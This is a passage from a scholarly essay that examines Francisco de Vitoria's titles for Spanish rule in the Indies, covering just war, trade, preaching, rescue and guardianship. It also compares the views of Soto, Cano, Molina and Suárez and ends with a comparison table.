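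The power to seize cities for safety makes the problem worse, because Vitoria does not clearly make it depend on guilt. He forbids the Spaniards to take the cities of frightened people once the Spaniards are safe. But if the people never stop being afraid, and the Spaniards therefore can never be safe, his next proposition seems to allow the seizure, so a town could lose its independence while still innocent.

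### When ownership changes hands

Suppose the ruler is clearly guilty. After months of patient reassurance, he agrees to a truce, invites the merchants to trade, and has ten of them killed for their cargo. The king's council examines the evidence and approves a war, which Spain wins. Up to this point, the Spaniards may have occupied land and built on it, but they have had no claim to own it.

Movable goods are the first property to change hands. Vitoria says that under the law of nations, gold, silver and clothing taken in a just war belong to the captor, even if they are worth more than the damage he suffered. He accepts a limit from Sylvester, an earlier writer on cases of conscience, who held that the victor must stop taking goods once he has fair satisfaction. The Spaniards could thus keep the gold in the ruler's storehouse, at least up to the amount he owed them.

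Land is harder to acquire. A victor may hold enemy land as compensation for damage, as a defence against further attacks, or as a punishment in proportion to the wrong. If he had to occupy most of the country to win, he must return it after the war and keep only what is just. Vitoria says it would be intolerable for Spain to seize the whole kingdom of France because the French had raided some flocks or burnt one district. For ten murders and the cost of the war, Spain might keep a harbour or a fort, or impose a tribute, but hardly keep a province. Pagden points out in *Defending Empire* that this duty to return occupied land seriously hindered later writers who wanted to justify intervention in other states.

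Vitoria says that a just cause of war is not always enough to justify deposing a ruler, and that it would be savage and inhumane to act as if it were. The wrongs must be numerous or very grave, or there must be no other way to get peace and security. A ruler who murders his guests during a truce might meet this standard. If Spain replaced him, it would acquire public dominium over his town, but that alone would not make its farmers' fields Spanish property.

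Even innocent people, such as farmers, might lose much of their property. Vitoria says that nobody should plunder them if the war can succeed without it. But if the enemy refuses to return what he has taken, and the injured side has no better way to recover its loss, it may take compensation from his innocent subjects. In a long war, it may strip all the enemy's subjects of their goods, because those goods help sustain the war.

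Vitoria's equal treatment of Christians and Indians does not extend to captivity. In the first lecture he defended taking captives by saying that it would be lawful against Christians too. In the second he reports that, by custom, Christians do not enslave one another in war, though they may hold prisoners for ransom. He allows even innocent women and children to be enslaved in wars against pagans because, he argues, such wars never end, and he gives the Saracens as his example. This reason does not apply to the Indians, who had no such history of war with Spain, but the custom did not protect them because they were not Christians.

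The result would be different if the ruler had killed the ten merchants because he sincerely believed, after careful inquiry and on the advice of learned and upright men, that they were about to seize the town. He would then be in the same position as the French in Burgundy. Vitoria says that the victor in such a case may recover his losses and the cost of the war, but may take nothing as punishment. Spain therefore could not punish the ruler by deposing him or confiscating land.

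This second rule is harsher than the one for frightened Indians, from whom the Spaniards could take no goods after a victory. The cost of sending an army across the Atlantic would be enormous for a single town. Because Vitoria allows a victor to take land as compensation, an innocent people could lose much of its territory to cover that cost.

### The prince as judge of his enemy

Each of these results depends on facts, such as why the ruler closed the market and whether the merchants had given him cause. Vitoria lets the prince who claims to have been wronged decide these facts. He writes in the first lecture that a prince waging a just war is by law "the judge of his enemies" and can sentence them according to their wrongdoing.

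Vitoria gives his reasons in the second lecture. No society could hold together without some power to deter people from harming the innocent. A state has this power over its own citizens, so the whole world must have it over anyone who is wicked and dangerous. The world can exercise this power only through princes. Since princes have no superior, they judge their own cases. Once a prince has justly begun a war, his enemies fall within his jurisdiction, as if he were their proper judge.

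This argument is circular. The prince has authority to judge the town only if his war is just, and the war is just only if the town has wronged him. He must therefore decide that the town is guilty before he has the authority to try it. An ordinary court does not have this problem, because it has jurisdiction over the accused whether or not he committed the crime.

Tragbar defends Vitoria by arguing that his world community has no ruler or troops of its own, so princes have to decide on its behalf and carry out its punishments. On her reading, the victor acts as a representative of all peoples, not simply for revenge, and aims to make good the wrong and bring the offender back into their community. His punishment must be proportionate and necessary, and it must distinguish the guilty from the innocent. This is a fair account of what Vitoria wanted a victor to do, but these limits apply mostly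 to the punishment. A prince could keep it moderate, spare the children and give back most of the land, and still have punished a town that had done nothing wrong. Tragbar also writes of the neutrality of rulers, which is hard to attribute to a king whose own merchants are the complainants. Vyšný likewise thinks that Vitoria both gave the just side superiority over its enemy and restrained it, but adds that the victors of the period were decidedly not the just and merciful judges Vitoria had asked for.

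Vitoria's rules apply to every prince equally. Pagden observes in *Defending Empire* that if Spain had refused entry to the French, the French would have had as good a right to make war on Charles V as he had to make war on the Indians. The same should be true of the invented town. If it is a complete community and the merchants rob it, its ruler may judge and punish Castile. Vitoria recognised that the Indians could wage lawful wars on one another, so he had little reason to deny them one against Spain. But if each ruler may judge the other, they can reach opposite verdicts, and only the ruler who wins the war can enforce his.

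Vitoria knew that princes could abuse this power. He says that the right of natural society gives Spain a title only if the seizure is "without guile or fraud" and the Spaniards do not look for "imaginary causes of war". If the Indians let them trade in peace, the Spaniards have no more reason to take their goods than those of Christians. At the end of the second lecture he adds that a prince should not seek occasions for war, and that a victor should think of himself as a judge between two states, not as the accuser of one. If the captain had sent men to start a fight in the market so that the ruler would close it, the conquest that followed would have given Spain no title, even if the king had carefully observed the other rules.

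The warnings do less to restrain a king who is honest but misinformed. He would learn about the closed market from the captain's letter, months later, and the captain might hope to govern the town. The duty to hear the other side is the best safeguard Vitoria provides, but he names nobody who could check whether the king had done so.

Salas argues in *Francisco de Vitoria on the ius gentium and the American indios* that Vitoria thought the conditions for a just war were wholly lacking in the Indies. This is a reasonable guess about Vitoria's private opinion, at least of the Peruvian war, given the reports of massacres in the first lecture and his angry letter about Peru. He is more guarded in the lectures. Discussing war over preaching, he says he has no doubt the Spaniards had to use force to continue their work there, but fears they went further than human and divine law allow. He does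 not say which wars were unjust or what Spain should give back, so the decision remained with the crown.

Vitoria held that someone who has fought an unjust war in ignorance must return whatever he has taken and not yet consumed, as soon as he learns the truth. Spain might have spent the town's gold by then, but the king would still have to give back the land. Somebody would first have to convince him that the captain's account was false.

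## Preaching, rescue, consent and guardianship as further grounds for Spanish rule

After the right of natural society and communication, Vitoria listed six more titles that could be lawful, and an eighth that he would not vouch for. Any one of them would be enough if it held. Under most of them, Spain acts on behalf of Indians who need help, often against their own rulers.

### The right to preach

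Vitoria held that Christians have a right to preach the Gospel in the Indians' lands. He based one argument on the right to travel and trade, reasoning that if Spaniards may live among the Indians, they may teach the truth to anyone willing to listen, above all the truth about salvation. He also argued that Christ commanded preaching, that the Indians would otherwise remain outside salvation, that natural law requires people to correct their brothers as well as love them, and that Christians have a duty to instruct their neighbours.

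Only the argument from travel could have persuaded a non-Christian, since the others assume that Christianity is true. Allemann, in *Empire and the Right to Preach the Gospel*, argues that the right to preach falls awkwardly between natural rights, which belong to everyone, and the faith, which binds only Christians. The Salamanca theologians usually kept the two apart. Even the right based on travel is a right to teach "the truth". A Muslim missionary in Seville could have said that he too was a traveller teaching the truth to willing hearers. Pagden, in *Defending Empire*, thinks that Vitoria's logic required Spain to admit such a man, though Spain would never have done so. Vitoria could have replied that the Muslim's doctrine was false, but an Indian ruler could not have applied a rule that admitted only true preachers. Vitoria had already conceded that Indians who heard both religions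 merely announced could not tell which was true.

Vitoria argues that if the Indians let the Spaniards preach freely, Spain has no cause for war, whether or not they accept the faith. If their lords or the people themselves stop the preaching, the Spaniards must first reason with them. They may then preach against the Indians' will and, if necessary, fight until they can do so safely. The same applies if a ruler lets missionaries speak but kills or punishes converts, or frightens others out of converting. Castilla Urbano (2023), in *La Escuela de Salamanca y los derechos humanos*, observes that Vitoria treats conversion as free but never questions the right to make the faith known.

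Some Indians might simply walk away when a missionary began to speak. Vitoria considered this a sin, but not a wrong to the preacher. In a course of 1534–5, which Allemann quotes, he said that the king of Spain had no more power over such unbelievers than Vitoria himself had over his fellow citizens, whom he could not compel to hear mass. On this view, a town's inhabitants could refuse to listen to a missionary but could not send him away, even if they all wanted him gone.

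Vitoria gave two reasons why obstructing preaching justifies war. It wrongs the Spaniards, who have a right to preach, and it harms the Indians, whose princes have no right to keep them from salvation. The second reason fits cases where a ruler silences a missionary his subjects want to hear, but it is less convincing when the people themselves silence him, because it is then unclear whom Spain would be rescuing.

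If there is no other way to carry on the mission, Spain may take the Indians' territory and replace their lords, as in other just wars. It must do no more than is necessary, and must aim at the Indians' welfare more than its own gain. Vitoria then added a warning that he had not attached to the right of trade, quoting St Paul: "All things are lawful unto me, but not all things are expedient." If wars, massacres and plunder hindered the conversion of the Indians, the Spaniards would have to abandon this method and look for another, because a single defect is enough to make an otherwise lawful act wrong.

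Suppose a ruler has expelled a friar and will not listen to reason. Spain has a just cause for war, but it should not fight if burning his town would turn the whole province against Christianity, because the war would then defeat its own purpose. The warning therefore protects even guilty Indians. But it concerns a war's effect on conversion, not the suffering the war causes, so only some other rule could forbid a massacre that a commander expected to lead to mass baptisms.

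### The pope's power to reserve the mission and the trade

Vitoria held that all Christians had the right to preach, but that the pope could entrust the American mission to Spain alone. The pope could forbid other Christians to preach or even trade there if this would help to spread the faith. He could arrange worldly affairs for a spiritual end, although he was not lord of the Indies. Vitoria argued that if Christians from every country rushed in, they would quarrel and obstruct one another, and the conversion of the Indians would suffer.

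In *The Papal bull Inter Caetera* of 4 May 1493, Alexander VI forbade people of every rank, "even imperial and royal", to go to the new lands for trade without Castile's permission, on pain of excommunication. Vitoria denied that the pope could give Castile the land, as Alexander claimed to do, but by his reasoning this ban could stand for as long as it served the mission.

The ban is hard to reconcile with a right of commerce open to all. Vitoria had just denied that Spain could shut out French merchants merely to keep an advantage for itself, yet he now allowed the pope to keep them out of Mexico. The formal answer is that the pope has authority over Christians, including French merchants, and that his ban binds only them and puts no duty on the Indians. It would still leave a Mexican trader with buyers from one European nation when he might have had buyers from several.

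Vitoria could also have said that the right to trade gives way to a good reason, such as a peaceful mission, but that would make the right weaker than it looked when he used it against the Indians. An Indian ruler who excluded Spaniards to keep religious peace would wrong them, yet the pope could exclude the French for much the same purpose. Vitoria's other reason, that Spain had earned the fruits of its discovery, is not spiritual, so on his own principles it could not give the pope power over anyone's trade.

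### Converts and their rulers

The third title applies when Indian princes use force or fear to drive converts back to idolatry. If other methods fail, Spain may go to war to stop them, and may depose rulers who persist. Vitoria bases this title on friendship as well as religion, because the converts have become friends and allies of Christians. Baptism alone thus makes a ruler's subject the ally of a foreign king. Vitoria does not require the convert to ask for help.

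Under the fourth title, if a large part of a people has become Christian, the pope may, for a reasonable cause, replace their unbelieving rulers with a Christian one, whether or not they ask for him. The converts need not have been persecuted. It is enough to fear that they will lapse under their present rulers or that the rulers will harass them. In his lecture on war, Vitoria insisted that a prince may fight only over a wrong that has already happened, but here he allows a ruler to be deposed over a danger that may never materialise. The pope must also avoid causing scandal, which for a theologian meant conduct that leads other people into sin.

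Vitoria argued that the Church could release Christian subjects from an unbelieving ruler because it could free Christian slaves from unbelieving masters, even masters who held them lawfully, and subjects are less tightly bound than slaves. He also noted that the Church could release a Christian wife from an unbelieving husband who persecuted her. The comparison with slavery supports less than he concludes from it, because a master who loses one slave keeps the others, while a ruler whom the pope deposes also loses his unconverted subjects. They acquire a Spanish king because of their neighbours' religion.

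Vitoria adds that the conversions could have been unlawful, even brought about by threats, so long as the people really were Christians. Gregg (2024), in *Vitoria's cosmopolitan potential realized*, quotes the modern translation, in which the converts may have come to Christ "either rightfully or wrongfully", and concludes that for Vitoria the goal of conversion outweighed what the Indians wanted. A defender could reply that a sincere Christian needs protection however he was converted, and that Vitoria condemned forced conversion. But by Vitoria's argument, a Spanish army that wrongly forced a province into baptism would also have created the conditions for a lawful title to rule there if the new faith became genuine.

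### Human sacrifice and the consent of its victims

Vitoria's fifth title rests on the duty to save innocent people from an unjust death. It applies where native rulers are tyrants, or where their laws harm the innocent, for example by allowing human sacrifice or the killing of people for food. The older English translation describes the people killed for food as "uncondemned", while the modern one, as Gregg quotes it, has "condemned criminals". The modern wording fits the argument less well, because a condemned criminal is not obviously innocent. Vitoria had discussed such practices in early 1538, in a *relectio* nominally about diet, as Pagden explains in *On Dietary Laws, or Self-Restraint*.

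Vitoria argues that the Spaniards need no authority from the pope to rescue victims, because God has made everyone, and princes especially, responsible for his neighbour. The Spaniards may save a victim on his way to death and force the Indians to give up such killing altogether. If the Indians refuse, Spain may make war on them, and it may replace their rulers if nothing else will end the killing.

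Vitoria had denied that Christian princes could punish the Indians for sins against nature, so he had to distinguish punishing human sacrifice from stopping it. The difference is that sacrifice has a victim. *Defending Empire* adds that native law was tyrannical because it sanctioned the sacrifices, whereas Christian states forbade theft and adultery. But Vitoria blurs his distinction by remarking that, in this context, Innocent IV was right to say that Christians could punish sins against nature.

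Vitoria argued that even if all the Indians approved of the sacrifices and wanted no rescue, this made no difference, because they had no right to give themselves or their children up to death. People can give away only what is theirs. As Pagden explains in *Defending Empire*, Vitoria thought that a man's body belongs to God, so he may no more offer himself for execution than kill himself.

That life belongs to God explains why a victim's consent does not make the killing lawful, but not why a foreigner may go to war to prevent it. A suicide also disposes of a life that belongs to God, yet Vitoria would hardly have accepted suicides in Castile as grounds for a French invasion. His case for war is good when the victims are captives or children, since others are killing them and they cannot escape. It is much weaker when the victim is a truly willing adult, but Vitoria treats both cases alike.

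Pagden complains that Vitoria does not say what else would count as tyranny. He also points out that rescuers should leave once they have stopped the killing, since Vitoria's law of war obliges a victor to return most of the land he occupied. On this reading, the title could justify an expedition but not a colony. Gregg objects that Vitoria gave the right of rescue only to Spain, while Pagden thinks that any ruler, Christian or not, could have exercised it. Vitoria's premise about neighbours supports Pagden. By the same reasoning, a Mexican ruler could have gone to war to save Caribbean islanders from a Spanish massacre, though Gregg is right that Vitoria never draws this conclusion.

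### Free choice and the cause of allies

The sixth title is a true and voluntary choice. Vitoria had dismissed the submissions that Spaniards actually obtained, because fear and ignorance had invalidated them. A choice would be valid if the Indians saw that the Spaniards governed wisely and humanely, and rulers and people together accepted the king of Spain of their own accord. Not everyone has to agree, because a state could decide nothing if a majority could not bind the rest.

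Vitoria does not require the agreement of unbelieving rulers when most people in a city or province are Christians. The majority may then choose a Christian prince for the whole state, even if the other inhabitants object. As precedent he cites the Franks, who deposed Childeric and made Pepin king with the approval of Pope Zacharias. He does not consider whether a pagan majority could remove a Christian ruler for the sake of its own religion.

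In *Defending Empire*, Pagden finds a difficulty in Vitoria's 1528 lecture on civil power, which held that even a whole commonwealth could not validly agree to rid itself of an established power. He infers that subjects could not lawfully call in outsiders against a legitimate ruler, however tyrannical. The Frankish example suggests how Vitoria might have answered, since the Franks replaced their king without abolishing their government.

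Under the seventh title, Spain could fight on behalf of allies and friends. Indian peoples sometimes waged lawful wars on one another, and the side that had suffered a wrong could call on the Spaniards for help and share the rewards of victory with them. Vitoria writes that the Tlaxcalans "are said" to have done this against the Mexicans, agreeing that the Spaniards should have whatever fell to them under the law of war.

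Spain's claim under this title can be no better than its ally's. Vitoria does not say what wrong the Mexicans had done to Tlaxcala, and Pagden notes that the story of the Tlaxcalans' request comes from Cortés, who had an obvious interest in telling it. Even if the story is true, the title would cover only the Mexicans' lands and would give Spain no right to rule the Tlaxcalans or any people who had taken no part in the war.

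Vitoria cited Abraham, who fought four kings on behalf of his allies although the kings had done him no wrong. He also cited the Romans, who had gained new provinces by defending their friends. Augustine and Aquinas had accepted the Roman Empire as lawful, and Vitoria could think of no legal ground for it other than wars in defence of allies. In Allemann's reading, the passage presents the pact with Tlaxcala as Roman imperialism put into practice in the New World. Rome is an awkward model because, as Pagden observes, it often acquired clients and then used its duty to protect them to justify conquest. Vitoria's requirement that the ally must have suffered a wrong is meant to exclude such pretexts, but Spain and its ally would decide whether there had been a wrong.

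### Guardianship

Vitoria said that the last title could be discussed but not asserted: "I dare not affirm it at all, nor do I entirely condemn it." If the Indians, though not wholly unintelligent, were so close to it that they could not run a lawful state, the king of Spain might govern them in their own interest, appointing governors for their towns and even giving them new lords. Vitoria argued that if some accident killed all their adults and left only boys, Spain's rulers could certainly take charge of the boys until they grew up. Out of charity towards their neighbours, they might do the same for adults who understood no more than boys.

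This picture of the Indians contradicts the evidence of orderly government and crafts that Vitoria had used to prove that they were owners. Here they have no proper laws or magistrates, no artisans, literature or careful agriculture, and cannot even manage their families. A people might have enough reason to own land but too little to govern well, so the two passages could consistently reach different conclusions about ownership and government, but their claims about whether the Indians had magistrates and workshops cannot both be true.

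Vitoria probably did not mean to endorse the second description. He attributes the Indians' dullness to reports from "those who have been among them" and assumes for the sake of argument that the reports are true. By contrast, he had introduced his earlier evidence as "the true state of the case". Towards the end, however, he says in his own voice that the Indians are of the type Aristotle called natural slaves, and that they "may in part be governed as slaves are". He does not reject the title, although anyone who accepts his earlier evidence has good reason to do so.

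Vitoria insisted that any such government must serve the Indians' welfare and not merely the Spaniards' profit, and said that all the danger to the soul lay here. *Defending Empire* concludes that under this condition Spain could not have shipped the gold and silver of Mexico and Peru to Europe to pay for its wars there. The comparison with children also implies that the guardian must leave once his wards can govern themselves, but Vitoria does not say who would decide when they could. After the League of Nations set up its mandates in 1919, which placed certain territories under the administration of outside powers, international lawyers looked to this passage for a precedent.

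### Trade, revenue and the duty to stay

Vitoria ended by asking what would follow if none of these titles applied, because the Indians had given no cause for war and did not want Spanish rulers. All travel and trade seemed bound to stop, with a loss to the royal treasury that he called intolerable. He answered that trade could continue without conquest, as the Portuguese had shown, and Pagden takes this as a tentative suggestion that the crown might copy them. The king could also protect his revenue without ruling the Indians by taxing the gold and silver that Spaniards brought away.

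These two answers suggest that Spain could have afforded to leave. But in his third answer, Vitoria said there were already so many converts that it would be neither expedient nor lawful for the king to give up the administration of those lands entirely. Pagden thinks that natural society and the rescue of the innocent were the only titles Vitoria gave any credence. That is hard to reconcile with the third answer, which depends on the converts.

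Gregg quotes another critic, Idris, who finds it incongruous that Vitoria could think the reasons for the conquest basically unjust and still hold that it would be unjust for the conquerors to leave. The two views are consistent, since wrongdoers can owe protection to the people they have endangered. A duty not to leave "entirely" also does not have to mean full Spanish rule. A treaty protecting Christians under native princes might have satisfied it, but Vitoria does not discuss one. He also does not explain how the duty to the converts fits with the duty to return land taken in an unjust war, so a king who put the converts first could admit that Spain had conquered Mexico unjustly and go on governing it.

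## Where other Salamanca theologians agreed and disagreed

Vitoria's colleagues and successors agreed with him that the Indians had truly owned their lands, and some defended this conclusion more firmly than he had. They disagreed about what reasons could outweigh the owners' refusal to let foreigners enter their country, trade there, dig for its gold, preach in it or govern it. They disagreed most about whether trade was such a reason.

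### The case for ownership

Domingo de Soto, who held the second chair of theology at Salamanca, doubted Spain's right to the Indies before Vitoria gave *De Indis*. In a *relectio* on dominium, he said he did not see where Spain got the right to take the Indians' goods "beyond this" or to subject them to its rule. Koskenniemi (2011), in *Empire and International Law*, prints the Latin and dates the lecture to 1535, while *Defending Empire* dates it to 1534. Scattola (2009), in *Domingo de Soto e la fondazione della Scuola di Salamanca*, also gives 1535 and adds that Soto spoke some months before Vitoria's classroom lectures on justice. On this evidence, Soto was not simply repeating Vitoria, his senior.

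The words "beyond this" imply that Soto had already allowed the Spaniards to take something. He denied them a general right to the Indians' property and obedience, but did not deny that they could ever have a claim against an Indian. He gave the lecture about four years before Vitoria set out the right of natural society and communication, so it cannot show what he thought of that title.

Melchor Cano, one of Vitoria's Dominican pupils, strengthened the case for ownership in a lecture of 1546. Vitoria had kept Aristotle's idea of natural slaves but reinterpreted them as people who do better under guidance. Cano rejected the idea. According to *Las bases ideológicas de la disputa sobre el dominium* (Pagden 2006), he argued that slavery can only be a legal condition. Roman law defined a slave as someone deprived of his liberty against nature, so nobody could be a slave by nature. Cano thought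 Aristotle had mistaken a disposition of mind for a legal status, in a way that flattered the Athenians.

Cano then considered the milder reading, on which Aristotle meant only that the wise should rule the foolish. Even if that were true, he said, it would give the wise no dominium. Authority over a people comes from the will of the community, and ownership of things comes from natural law, so neither comes from wisdom or grace. Cano's argument rules out Vitoria's concession that the Indians' supposed dullness might give Spain some right over them.

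Later members of the school took similar positions. Luis de Molina, a Jesuit born in 1535, held that a person too weak in body or mind to support himself might choose to serve someone else, and would owe that person respect and obedience, but would not become that person's property. Juan de la Peña, a pupil of Soto who lectured at Salamanca between 1560 and 1563, taught that the errors of Indian societies were ones anyone might make without proper guidance, and that a man in error keeps all his natural rights. In 1583 Domingo de Salazar, the Dominican bishop of Manila, wrote that "nearly all writers in Spain and even in the Indies" condemned the conquests. He exaggerated, since the conquest had learned defenders, but his remark is fairly accurate for the Salamanca theologians.

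### Gold that nobody had mined

Vitoria had argued that Spaniards could share in whatever the Indians left open to other foreigners and could, as first occupants, take gold that nobody had yet appropriated. Soto rejected both claims in *De iustitia et iure* ("On Justice and Law"), published in the 1550s. He wrote that the law of nations had divided the regions of the earth, so even if the people of a region held such things in common, foreigners could not take possession of them "without the consent of those who live there". In the longer quotation that Pagden gives, Soto is referring to deposits that the Indians themselves regarded as abandoned.

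Vitoria and Soto understood the word "common" differently. For Vitoria, pearls in the sea and gold in the ground could still be common to mankind, because the division of the earth had not assigned them to anyone. Soto thought that the division had given each people its own region, including whatever its members had not yet divided among themselves. A village pasture is common in Soto's sense. Every villager may graze a cow on it, but a stranger cannot bring his herd there just because no individual owns the grass.

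Soto illustrated the point with Vitoria's example of France and Spain. He said that the French could not enter Spain "for this reason", nor Spaniards enter France, without the consent of the people there. *Defending Empire* concludes from this that the Spaniards had in effect been mining illegally and should return what they had taken. If Soto was right, some of the metal that Vitoria had said the king could tax belonged to the Indians.

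Whether Soto accepted the rest of the trade title is less clear. Koskenniemi calls his views on relations between Indians and Spaniards indistinguishable from Vitoria's in all relevant respects, while Pagden thinks Soto was generally more radical. Pagden is right about gold, but the evidence on ordinary commerce is thinner. Soto rules out entry for the purpose of taking treasure, and a merchant who buys gold from its owner takes nothing without consent. Soto also approved of exchange. Scattola explains that Soto put a long discussion of dominium before his account of contracts because people can exchange only what they already own.

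Still, his principle is hard to reconcile with Vitoria's right of commerce. If a people may keep strangers away from metal it is not using, it is unclear why it may not also keep them out of its market. Soto rejected the part of the title that would have let Spaniards take goods without paying, but the passage on gold does not settle whether he thought a ruler could refuse merchants who were willing to pay.

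### Whether a people may keep foreigners out

Cano denied that the law of nations gave anyone a right to enter another's territory. He held that this law belongs to natural law only "in the third degree", at some distance from its first principles, so it depends on human interpretation and people can change or repeal it. Pagden points out that Vitoria himself had on other occasions treated the law of nations as positive law, meaning law made by humans.

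Cano also thought it absurd that any such law should forbid a prince to control the movements of foreigners in his own territory. It would have prevented the king of Spain from refusing entry to the king of France, contrary to both actual practice and the law of Castile. Fernando Vázquez de Menchaca, a civil lawyer of the same generation, gave an account of the law of nations that supports this appeal to practice. He held that its rules began as the civil laws of particular peoples and over the ages became the practice of most peoples "governed by customs and laws". If so, anyone who asserts a right of free entry has to show that most peoples, unlike Castile, had adopted it.

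Cano chose a poor example, because Vitoria claimed the right only for visitors who do no harm, and a king of France arriving in Castile might well be dangerous. A French cloth merchant would have been a better test, but in that case Vitoria had already accepted the consequence that Cano found absurd. Vitoria could have replied that the Castilian law was unreasonable and therefore void, but not that practice was irrelevant, because he had himself appealed to the consent of most of mankind.

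In his better-known objection, Cano grants the right for the sake of argument. Vitoria had described the Spaniards as merchants and as ambassadors, whom the law of nations protects. Cano replied that they had gone to America as conquerors, not as merchants or ambassadors, and that nobody would describe Alexander the Great as a traveller. Pagden prints the Latin in a note as *nisi vocetur Alexander peregrinus* ("unless Alexander is to be called a traveller").

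Cano compared the Spaniards to Alexander, who crossed borders, stayed in foreign cities and needed provisions from the people he met, but was not a traveller with a right to hospitality. Hospitality is owed to someone who accepts that he is a guest. An army that enters a country to subdue it cannot complain of an injury when the inhabitants block the road. Because Cano's objection is about what the Spaniards did, it could be answered in a particular case by showing that a ship had really come to trade.

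Luis de Molina summarised Vitoria's view and then said that the opposite seemed true. *Impressions of Luis de Molina about the Trade of African Slaves* (Joner, 2015) translates the main passages from his treatise, *De iustitia et iure*. In his view, foreigners may settle, trade, fish and mine in a country only as long as its inhabitants do not prohibit them. Its rulers may reserve the country's common things for its own people, and a refusal does foreigners no injury that could justify war.

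Molina did not dispute that a real wrong can justify war, or that harmless trade is normally lawful, but he denied that a people needs a good reason to forbid it. Vitoria held that strangers have a right to trade, which a refusal without cause takes from them, while Molina thought they have only a permission, which the owners may withdraw. If a man gathers fallen apples in the orchard of a neighbour who has never minded, and the neighbour tells him to stop, perhaps out of bad temper, the man loses a convenience but nothing that belonged to him. Likewise, on Molina's account, a ruler who closes his market out of dislike for Spaniards may be ungenerous, but he has not wronged them.

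Molina made an exception for serious need. He held that charity requires an owner to help a person who gravely lacks something, and that the division of property does not prevent that person from using what they need, even against the owner's will. Vitoria had taught much the same about people in danger of death. But Vitoria thought the original division of property had also left strangers other freedoms, including harmless travel, whereas Molina let them insist only on what they seriously needed. On Molina's view, a starving crew could demand food and water from a coastal town, but the town could turn away a merchant who only wanted a better price.

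Vitoria argued that the Indians could not admit other foreigners and exclude only Spaniards. Molina replied that a province which shares its common things with some foreigners "has not lost its freedom" to refuse others. A favour to Venetian merchants would not give the Genoese a right to the same favour.

Joner also lists six just causes of war that Molina recognised: unjust invasion, rebellion, a grave insult to authority, military help to an enemy, support for criminals, and the breaking of an agreement. Refusal to trade is not among them, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits the obstruction of preaching, which Molina accepted as a cause. The last cause listed suggests that commerce could still lead to war on his view, because a ruler who broke a trade treaty might have committed a wrong, though one who had never agreed to trade would be free to refuse.

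Molina's discussion of Angola shows how little this protected rulers who had once let Europeans in. He recounts that one Angolan king attacked the Portuguese who had come with missionaries, imprisoning some and killing others. A later king accepted their gifts and military help for four years, then attacked them too. Molina concluded that, after these injuries, the Portuguese could justly enslave Angolans in the war that followed. He was much more sceptical about wars among Africans, most of which he called robberies, and thought people captured in them had usually been enslaved unjustly.

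### Preaching as the exception

Molina ranked the right to evangelise above the interest of any nation's leaders, and held that Christians could use war to make a nation allow preaching. He added that foreigners on an evangelising mission could carry on some trade with a nation against its will. But he thought it better to send a small party of missionaries to enter peacefully and negotiate than to open the country by force.

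Molina's exception partly restores the right to trade that he had rejected in Vitoria, since a ruler could refuse other merchants but not one who was supplying a mission. Molina presumably meant only enough trade to support the preachers, but the exception gave a captain who wanted to trade a strong reason to bring a friar. It also raises the question Molina had asked about Vitoria's argument, why the owners' refusal should not be final. Molina's answer depends on the truth of Christianity, so it could not have persuaded an Indian ruler. Vitoria at least based the right to trade mostly on reasons he thought such a ruler could recognise.

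Cano accepted the right to preach, but held that it gave no secular prince a right to anyone's property. On Pagden's reading, his argument limited the crown in America to political sovereignty. The king no more owned the Indians' land and goods than he owned his subjects' property in Naples or Aragon. On this view, the Indians could have lost their political authority without losing their property, because the two were separate kinds of dominium.

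The evidence for Soto's view is less direct. Koskenniemi writes that Soto and Molina agreed with Vitoria that Spain had to remain in the Indies to protect the innocent and continue preaching, and that it could use force if the Indians kept harassing priests or converts. He cites only Vitoria for this. The passages that Joner translates support the claim well for Molina on preaching. For Soto, the claim would be consistent with his 1535 lecture, in which he denied Spain a right to rule but left some room for lesser claims.

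Francisco Suárez, a Jesuit and the last major figure of the school, seems to have been stricter than Vitoria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he rejected evangelisation as an excuse for war and upheld the legitimacy of non-Christian governments that kept within natural law. This clearly rules out a war to spread the faith, which Vitoria also ruled out, but the summary does not say that Suárez condemned a war to protect a preacher from attack.

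### Rescue and care

The theologians agreed that Christians could not punish Indians for sins against nature. Suárez remarked that if God wished to take revenge on the pagans for their sins, he could do so himself. But Vitoria's fifth title, which allowed intervention to defend victims, found wide support. Cano accepted it only as a defence of the innocent, which did not entitle the rescuer to property.

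Vitoria had said that rescuing victims of human sacrifice was lawful even if they consented. Soto's account of natural law gives this some support. He thought that prolonged bad custom could obscure what nature teaches, so a whole people might sincerely approve of a practice that was wrong. On this account, their approval does not make the killing right. The argument is risky, because a foreigner can use it to dismiss anything the inhabitants say in defence of their customs.

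Suárez extended the idea of rescue well beyond human sacrifice. *Defending Empire* reports that he thought the law of nations might sanction a war against Henry VIII of England. Henry had harmed no other state by breaking with Rome, but Suárez believed he had injured his own people so severely that others might attack him to prevent further collapse. Vitoria had used this justification against rulers who had people killed. Extending it to injuries to a people's religion would let a prince with strong beliefs justify war against many more governments.

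Cano disagreed with Vitoria about guardianship. Even if the Indians were like children who needed education, he argued, the Spaniards could not conquer them in order to take them into their care. Acting for another person's good is a duty of charity, he said, and charity can never involve coercion. He compared the crown to a beggar, who may be due alms but has no power to extract them.

The comparison sounds odd, because the crown was supposed to be giving help rather than asking for it. Cano argues that a person can have a moral claim without any right to enforce it. Perhaps the Indians ought to have accepted good teachers, as a rich man ought to give to the poor, but neither duty allows the other party to use force. The same reasoning would weaken Vitoria's arguments for the right to travel where they rest on love of one's neighbour. If that love is a duty of charity, a people that turns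 strangers away may sin without doing them an injury they have a right to avenge.

Cano could consistently forbid a forced guardianship and still allow the rescue of victims. A rescuer uses force against the killer, and the victim normally welcomes the help. The two positions conflict only in the case that Vitoria insisted on, where the victim wants to die. The rescuer then coerces the person he is helping, which Cano's rule about charity seems to forbid.

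None of these disagreements led the school to demand that Spain leave at once. Koskenniemi says that most of the Spanish theologians thought the conquest had begun unlawfully, but feared that leaving abruptly would undo the work of conversion. Some did not expect Spain to stay permanently. Bartolomé Carranza, a Dominican who became archbishop of Toledo, estimated that another sixteen to eighteen years might be enough, though Vitoria had never given an estimate.

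The table compares the four writers who bear most directly on the right of trade.

| Question | Vitoria | Soto | Cano | Molina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Indians own their lands? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do foreigners have a right to trade? | Yes, if they do no harm | Unclear, but no right to unmined gold without consent | No, a prince may control foreigners | No, except in serious need or in support of a mission |
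| Does refusing trade justify war? | It can, if persuasion fails | Unclear | No, since there is no right to enforce | No, since refusal is not a wrong |
| Does obstructing preaching justify war? | Yes, if necessary and not harmful to conversion | Yes, according to Koskenniemi | He accepts the right to preach, but it gives no property | Yes, though peaceful missionaries are better |
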